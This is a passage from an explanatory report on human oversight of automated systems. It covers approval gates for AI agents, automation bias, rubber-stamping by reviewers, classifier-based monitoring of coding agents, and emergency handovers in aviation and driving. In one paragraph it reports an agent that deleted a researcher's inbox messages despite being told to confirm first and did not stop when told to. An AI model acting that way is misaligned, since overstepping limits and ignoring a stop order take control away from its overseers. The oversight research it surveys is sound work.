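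A designer can reasonably put fewer restrictions on starting a protection than on cancelling one. The operator at Salem who tripped the reactor by hand risked, at worst, a needless shutdown, so there is little reason to restrict manual trips. Cancelling a protection can do much more damage, so a designer may require a deliberate act, a second indication or a second person if there is time. Where there is no time, as with a relay that finishes in milliseconds, people can override the protection only by disabling the device beforehand or reversing its action afterwards.

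An override must also work under the conditions in which someone would use it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the authority to overrule MCAS, and they used the cut-out switches to do so. The switches also cut off the electric motor that moved the tail, so the crew had to move it with a hand wheel. At the aircraft's high speed, the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the wheel. They restored the electric motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

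## Human approval before a consequential action

If an action can wait a few minutes or longer, a machine can prepare it and leave the decision to a person. An approval gate is the point where the machine stops and waits for that decision. It is the standard way to put a human in the loop, and organisations use it for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending a large payment, deleting a database or reconnecting a damaged power line.

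### How an approval gate works

An AI agent that manages a hospital's computer systems might propose deleting some old appointment records. Its designers must first decide which actions require approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common three-step method. One set of rules blocks some actions, another allows low-risk actions, and a person decides everything else. Designers usually sort the actions by reversibility and potential harm. The hospital's agent might be allowed to read the appointment list, barred from accessing prescriptions, and required to ask before deleting anything.

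The approver then needs to see what they are approving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary of the action, a signal of how reversible it is, the agent's reasons, and a choice between approving, rejecting and editing. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial use show only a raw command on a single line. At the hospital, a useful prompt would show how many records the agent will delete, which dates they cover and whether a backup exists.

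If checking these facts takes ten minutes, the machine has to ask at least ten minutes before the deadline.

If nobody answers, the agent usually waits by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a stricter version for Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. After an automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent must turn to a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, the process ends. Waiting is suitable when the agent wants to delete records, but when a reservoir is about to overflow, designers need to provide a second approver or a temporary measure that gains time.

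Finally, the system should record the exact proposal, what the approver saw, who decided, when and why, and what the machine did next. The last item matters because an action can change between approval and execution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to follow an approved action through to its lasting effect and to deliberately cause the failures that the gate is supposed to handle. The author's own approval queue failed this audit because the software stopped enforcing the gate when a required program was missing.

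A gate also has to work even if the agent does not cooperate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Why rare harms are hard to catch

An approval gate that passes every technical test still depends on the person who uses it. Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and a reviewer blocks 70% of the harmful actions and 2% of the rest.

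| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound actions | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All actions | About 207 | About 9,793 | 10,000 |

The reviewer stops seven harms and lets three pass. Only 7 of the 207 blocks, about 3%, are correct. Someone who approved everything without looking would make 10 mistakes, while this fairly careful reviewer makes about 203. The careful reviewer is still the better choice if a harm is more than about 29 times as bad as a needless block, but a manager who counts only mistakes would prefer the one who approves everything.

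A reviewer who checks 50 actions a day sees a harmful one about once every 20 working days. Nearly every block holds up a colleague who did nothing wrong and will probably say so. Approvals almost always turn out fine, and the reviewer may never hear about the three that did not. The reviewer therefore learns to expect that the next action is safe and that blocking it would be a mistake. This expectation is hard to train away because it is almost always correct.

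McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that new rules require a person who can override the machine, but that employers penalise people for doing so.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

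*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. All of them had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

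Professionals make the same errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion presented as an AI system's, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

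The machine's influence is harder to see when a decision has no single correct answer, as is often the case. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin flip had decided in advance which one the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

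This deference isn't necessarily an error, since the agent made an honest case for each option and may have persuaded some analysts. The coin flip's direct effect on the final policy recommendation was also smaller and could be due to chance. Still, an approver who sides with the machine this reliably provides little independent check.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires two people to authorise an action, so that neither can carry it out alone. Banks use such rules for large payments, and armed forces use them for handling nuclear weapons. The rule protects against a dishonest insider as long as the two people do not collude. To protect against honest mistakes, they must also judge the action independently.

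Suppose that two reviewers must both approve each action in the earlier example. If they judge independently, a harmful action passes only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. They therefore stop about nine of the ten harms, up from seven with one reviewer. Needless blocks also almost double, to about 396, because either reviewer can block an action. If the second reviewer copies the first, the pair still stops only seven harms.

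Most real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that two of the ten harmful actions look harmless on the standard screen, and that each reviewer catches seven of the other eight. A second reviewer then raises the total from 7 to about 7.9, and adding more reviewers can never raise it above 8. The organisation would do better to give the second reviewer a different screen.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions, so a second person at the same display evidently does not provide an independent check. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events.

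Independence therefore depends on arrangements that an organisation can check. The two people should draw on different sources where possible, decide before they confer, and have no reason to fear contradicting each other. They should also not consult the same AI model, because both may then repeat its judgement. McClune cites reports that OpenAI contractors whose job was to grade a model's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

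### Whether a person improves the decision

Approval gates rest on the assumption that a person and a machine together decide better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average loss was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. Results were worse for decisions, such as whether to approve an action, and better for creating content, such as text or images.

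People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a bird identification study, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

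The AI systems in those experiments are now old. Later studies with current systems are mostly consistent with the result, but they cover particular tasks and do not amount to a new meta-analysis.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

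The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so people added very little. They seem to have done worst on the commands that the classifier missed, though six catches are too few to be sure.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a real user, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe, but wants independent verification of the company's related claims about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

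Yan ran a smaller experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. In one group, a model selected which actions to refer to the person for approval. It referred all seven, and people approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a person can welcome cheap travel insurance without having asked for it.

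In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did better with AI than without it, as the meta-analysis would predict. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided by itself, so it does not show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone.

If this pattern holds, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for human approval as machines improve. The remaining reasons are value judgements and knowledge that only the person has, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test involved neither.

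### How people approve the actions of AI agents

The best data on how people use approval gates over time comes from programming agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, which at that time asked before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

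Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

Anthropic reported that users who still saw prompts accepted 93% of them in March 2026 and 97% in August. It takes the second figure to suggest that many people approve by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because the careful reviewer in the 10,000-action example also approves 98%. The experiment is better evidence, since testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

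Many users had also removed the approval step themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the possible consequences. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it covers about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

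In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer of agent actions for new sessions on several plans. Many users now see an individual action only when the classifier repeatedly rejects the agent's actions.

### Is oversight eroding or changing form?

These figures could mean that people stop paying attention. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Automatic approval and interruptions would then both rise with experience, because people would let the agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand.

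Other evidence supports the second reading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to run a single action, so they still exercise some judgement.

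However, the reasons for interrupting make the rise less reassuring. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Most of these interruptions steer the agent towards a better result. They might also catch a harmful action, but the interruption rate does not measure that. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

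*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, even when it looks like growing trust.

People supervising an AI agent seem to keep watching whether it is doing useful work but lose interest in whether each command is safe. That is tolerable when they can undo the damage, but monitoring cannot replace approval when an action is quick and irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude to classify the actions, about half of which are in software engineering. If this is roughly right, requiring approval for irreversible actions would send reviewers about 80 of every 10,000 actions.

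### Which remedies work

#### Fewer and better-chosen gates

Nearly everyone who writes about approval fatigue recommends requesting approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points instead of approval of every action.

Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 400 of the 10,000 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones. With the same error rates as before, the reviewer makes about eight needless blocks instead of 200, and 45% of all blocks are right. That should encourage the reviewer to take later requests seriously. But the reviewer now stops only 6.3 harms on average, down from seven, because the filter let one through and the reviewer still misses 30% of the rest. Adding the filter stops more harm only if better attention raises the reviewer's catch rate above 78%.

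One group in Yan's study set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked.

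This may partly be a selection effect. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. Yan also recruited some of this group separately instead of assigning everyone at random. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will think more about each one.

Asking people to approve plans instead of single steps also reduces prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, while a person who sees every detail may miss the one that matters. A machine could check the details while a person judges the plan. In early tests,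 Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A check with roughly those error rates would stop about eight of the ten harms in the example and block about 40 sound actions.

#### Information from another source

An approver who relies on the agent's explanation can end up judging how well the agent argues. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's messages from its classifier, which receives only the user's requests and the agent's actions. When the company's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the cases where the agent had overstepped. This evidence comes from a small test set and concerns a machine reviewer, but the analysts' repetition of their agent's talking points suggests that people have the same weakness.

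At the hospital, the number of records to delete should come from the database, and the approver should be able to open a few of those records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that longer explanations from the machine can increase misplaced trust, so more information is useful only if it helps the approver detect the machine's errors.

#### A judgement recorded first

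People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvers record their own view before the agent's recommendation appears. These records also show auditors how often the recommendation changes approvers' minds.

This remedy has some direct experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to request it and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. People still followed some of the wrong advice, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

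Writing down an answer does not stop people from abandoning it. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is reasonable, but a coin flip had decided which side the agent favoured. An organisation could require a written reason for each switch, or send disagreements to a second person who has not seen the agent's case.

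#### A cooling-off delay

A cooling-off delay postpones an approved action for a set time, during which people can cancel it. The meal experiment did not test this kind of delay, because its 30-second wait came before the advice.

Gun control provides better evidence that delays prevent irreversible harm. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated that laws requiring a wait before a handgun purchase reduce gun homicides in US states by about 17%. Those laws probably work by giving an impulse time to pass. Approvers more often fail through inattention, and a delay is unlikely to make them read a request they didn't read the first time.

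A delay is more likely to help if it brings in somebody new. The hospital could tell each department that its old records will be deleted in a week, and a researcher who still needs them could object. But a controller deciding whether to reconnect the hospital's power supply cannot wait that long.

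## Handing control over during an emergency

In an emergency handover, a person has to take over a system while it is still running, often because the machine has reached the limit of what it can do. Unlike at an approval gate, where the machine waits for the person to decide, there may be too little time left to act, so even a competent and willing person can fail.

### How much time a handover needs

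Let *B* be the time budget, meaning the time between the alert and the last moment at which a person could still prevent the harm. A handover can work only if:

*B* > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

A person taking over in an emergency must act some time before the harm would occur, because the intervention takes time to work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.25 seconds. An alert four seconds before a collision therefore leaves the driver 2.75 seconds to start braking.

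*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them conducted in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Comparisons within the studies show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Difference in average takeover time |
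|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and having no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A larger time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alert with sound instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect.

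Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time, so a driver who took over slowly might have been able to do it faster. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The average was 2.25 seconds when the situation was urgent.

Even that figure may be too optimistic for a real emergency. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so they got faster with practice, while a driver in a real emergency is usually facing one for the first time. On the other hand, participants may feel less need to hurry in a simulator because nobody gets hurt.

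### Why the slowest people matter more than the average

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would fail a large share of drivers. Takeover times are also skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, the share of drivers who respond too late would be:

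| Time budget | Too late, log-normal curve | Too late, bell curve with the same average and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 41% | 50% |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 0.02% |

An engineer who assumed a bell curve would expect about 180 responses per million takeovers to take longer than ten seconds, while the skewed curve gives about 8,000. The average is nearly useless for finding this difference.

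The true tail of takeover times may be worse, because the averages leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot predict crashes, which may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, but those takeovers were not critical, so some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry.

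Giving every driver much more time to take over also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, then get worse if the extra time becomes too long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This approach is promising but unproven, and it helps only if the car detects its own limit early enough to give the driver that time.

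Takeover time is also a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation. Researchers usually measure it up to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A driver can do either within a second without knowing what is wrong.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 took over almost instantly but still lost the aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012).

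The captain left the cockpit to rest around two in the morning, shortly before the aircraft crossed a stormy region. Two copilots stayed at the controls. The captain had implied that the less experienced one, who was flying, would be in charge, but had not said so in front of both copilots.

At 2:10:05, ice in the speed probes corrupted the speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed and slowed. The left display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and about 44 seconds after the disconnection the aircraft was briefly close to stable flight. Then the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose.

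The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The crew noticed within moments that something was wrong, but they never reached a shared understanding of the problem. The alarm indicated that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The message screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not show that the speeds were unreliable. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made the crew fear flying too fast. Both copilots had practised for unreliable speeds in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the flood of messages they now faced.

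The stall warning then misled them further. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

The BEA considered the initial surprise normal for any crew. It also found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed either. Those flights landed safely, so this kind of handover usually worked, but that is weak evidence that the design is safe, for the same reason that a good average takeover time is.

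### The Tempe crash

In Tempe, Arizona, the problem was time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The investigation by NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
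|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a collision course and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
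| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company expected the driver to handle real emergencies during the pause but did not alert the driver when one had begun.

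Tempe police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g. At that rate, stopping short of the pedestrian would have required full braking from about 1.1 seconds before impact. The alert came 0.9 seconds after that point, so the time budget in the inequality was negative, and no driver could have stopped the car in time by responding to the alert.

NTSB still found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, because she could have seen the pedestrian without an alert. The arrangement therefore depended on constant attention, but the driver was streaming a television show and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the videos of the remaining one.

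Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its own system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that the automatic braking would have mattered more than the warning. The warning gave the driver only about 1.4 seconds to start braking in time for a full stop, which is too short for many drivers.

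### Designs that avoid an abrupt handover

#### A period in which nobody has to act

Nuclear engineers often avoid a rushed handover by giving operators a long time before they must act. German standards and European utilities' requirements for new reactors include a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must control an accident for the first half hour without operator action. Engineers analysing a plant's safety assume that operators do nothing useful in that time. The European utilities also require an hour before anyone has to act outside the control room. Some newer reactors, such as the Westinghouse AP1000, can go 72 hours without operator action in the accidents their designers planned for.

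The half hour gives the crew time to compare instruments, find the right procedure and call for help. But they can still act sooner, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling within about five minutes. Restrictions on cancelling a protection therefore matter even in a plant that needs no early action.

#### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

A car cannot wait half an hour, but it can be designed to stop. UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, allows drivers to stop watching the road under set conditions. When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand":

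1. The car asks the driver to take over and continues to drive.
2. If the driver does not respond, the car intensifies the warning within four seconds.
3. If there is still no response after at least ten seconds, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The car can start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

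On the log-normal curve above, about eight in every thousand drivers would not have responded within ten seconds. After an abrupt handover, nobody would be driving their cars. Under the regulation, the cars keep driving themselves and then stop, so safety no longer requires every driver to satisfy the inequality.

The software must still drive competently after it requests that the driver take over. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation has allowed since a 2022 amendment took effect, ten seconds of driving and a gentle stop cover about 520 metres. This is manageable if the car is approaching a motorway exit on its map, but much harder if the request was made because the sensors are failing. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also in danger from the traffic behind it, so "minimal risk" means the best option left, which may be far from safe.

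#### Reducing functions gradually

A machine can also give up part of its work before giving up all of it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that a robot in difficulty could slow down, work in a smaller area, stop using a skill that depends on a faulty sensor, or continue only under constant supervision. Each reduced mode needs its own explicit limits, because a robot with a failed camera differs from a working one in more than speed. The survey also recommends limiting repeated attempts to recover automatically and restoring full operation only after someone has resolved the fault and renewed the machine's authority.

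Slowing down can gain a lot of time. In the earlier braking example, a driver travelling at 20 metres a second who learns of an obstacle 60 metres ahead has 1.75 seconds to start braking. At 10 metres a second, the driver has about 5.4 seconds, because the car approaches more slowly and needs less distance to stop.

Flight 447 might have benefited from a reduced autopilot mode. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot could not safely continue as before, but holding the existing nose angle and thrust for a minute would have given the crew time to read the messages. Pilots learn to do something similar by hand when they lose their speed readings at cruising altitude, though it is uncertain whether the reduced mode would have worked in that night's turbulence.

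### When the machine takes over from the pilot

Control sometimes has to pass from a person to a machine. Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft if its pilot becomes unable to fly. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

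A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button. It can also start automatically, for example after a related system has kept the aircraft in an emergency descent because of low cabin pressure. Autoland chooses an airport using factors such as runway size and weather, flies there, reports its position by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

AINonline's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) describes the system's first real use, on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely. On the way it broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said that the pilots had left the system on because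 the situation was complex and that they were ready to take back control.

Autoland had inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure and could not directly check whether they were conscious. The inference is still a sensible default, because unconscious pilots cannot start Autoland themselves and conscious pilots can cancel it. But the design served conscious pilots poorly. One of them said by radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The flight manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again.

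These gaps arose because Garmin and regulators had assessed the system on the assumption that nobody on board could fly. They therefore accepted lower reliability than they would for an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 uses, an aircraft with an unconscious pilot crashes 95 times in 100, and a healthy crew with the same fault crashes once in 10,000. Autoland would then be 950 times less likely to crash than the aircraft with the unconscious pilot, but ten times more likely to crash than the healthy crew. A pilot who feels confused while wearing an oxygen mask may not know which comparison applies.

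Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but there was still only one recorded real activation. That one success is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that failed half the time would also have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes from Garmin's tests.

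### What a transfer protocol should record

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording, for any transfer of authority, who or what held control, when this changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. The three cases show why each of these details is useful.

| | Flight 447 | Tempe | King Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held control | One copilot was flying, but leadership passed informally to the other | The software, until the driver steered | Autoland, with two pilots able to cancel it |
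| When control changed | Clear for the autopilot; the copilots later switched without announcing it | 0.02 seconds before impact | When Autoland engaged automatically |
| What information passed | The autopilot was off, but not that the speeds were unreliable | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact | A false report to controllers that the pilots were incapacitated |
| Whether the recipient accepted | Yes at first; unclear during the later switches | Too late to matter | Autoland engaged, and the pilots chose to leave it on |

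During an emergency, the people involved need the same facts that a written record later gives investigators. According to the survey, the handover should convey the present state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. In Tempe, even "pedestrian ahead, brake now" would have been more useful than a bare sound if it had come several seconds earlier.

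Pilots confirm a transfer of control with a three-part exchange. One says "you have the controls", the other replies "I have the controls", and the first repeats the original words. The first pilot keeps flying until the other has answered. A machine can likewise keep control until the person confirms, and move to a safe state if no confirmation comes before a deadline. Regulation 157 applies much of this logic and also requires cars to store the time of each transition demand, takeover and minimal-risk manoeuvre.

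Without a rule for handing over control, each side can reasonably expect the other to act. In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed its braking for a second so that the driver could respond, but the driver was acting as though the software would cope. Neither braked during that second. On Flight 447, the second copilot said "controls to the left" and took priority without the standard announcement. His colleague took it back almost immediately, also without announcing it. Later, both moved their control sticks at the same time. An A330 adds the two pilots' inputs together, so opposing movements can cancel out.

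An organisation can look for this confusion before an accident by asking the operator at random moments during a simulation who is in control, then comparing the answers with the machine's log. Any mismatch means a handover has failed, even if it has not yet caused a problem.

### Are people the natural fallback for novel events?

Designers often treat people as the natural fallback for unforeseen events, because people can reason about situations that nobody programmed for. There is good evidence that people can do this when they have time. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. Like the crew of Flight 447, the pilots faced many fault messages. But their aircraft remained controllable, and there were five of them in the cockpit. They spent about 50 minutes working through the messages before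 preparing to land, and everyone on board survived.

The two crews differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. Still, it is consistent with the other cases. Engineers restarting the Spanish grid had hours, while the safety driver in Tempe had one second after looking up. The survey of robot safety likewise assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection, and gives people the ambiguous and high-consequence decisions when they have enough time to respond.

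The referral rule for single decisions can account for time pressure if the person's error rate depends on the time available. Suppose a machine gets an unfamiliar kind of emergency wrong 30% of the time. A person might get it wrong 5% of the time with ten minutes to think and 60% of the time with five seconds. The person is the better fallback when there are ten minutes, but the machine is better when there are five seconds, even though it is bad at the task. Comparing the machine with a well-rested expert who has all the facts would wrongly favor the person in the five-second case.

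A person taking control needs information as much as time. The pilots of Flight 447 had over four minutes, but their displays did not show what had failed, and they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Several machines may also need a supervisor's help at once, in which case the time allowed for each handover has to include the wait while the supervisor deals with the others.

Designers who want to rely on human judgement in a novel emergency have to give operators the time and information to exercise it. A grid controller that reaches its limits could hold its present settings, leave the protective relays working, and show the operator which readings it has flagged as unreliable. The operator could then spend ten minutes working out what has happened, without having to act within seconds to prevent a blackout.

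## Stopping a system and exercising emergency powers

In an emergency, a person may want to use one of three separate powers. A halt prevents the machine from taking any further action. An override replaces a single action and leaves the machine running. A suspension of rules lets the person do things that are normally forbidden.

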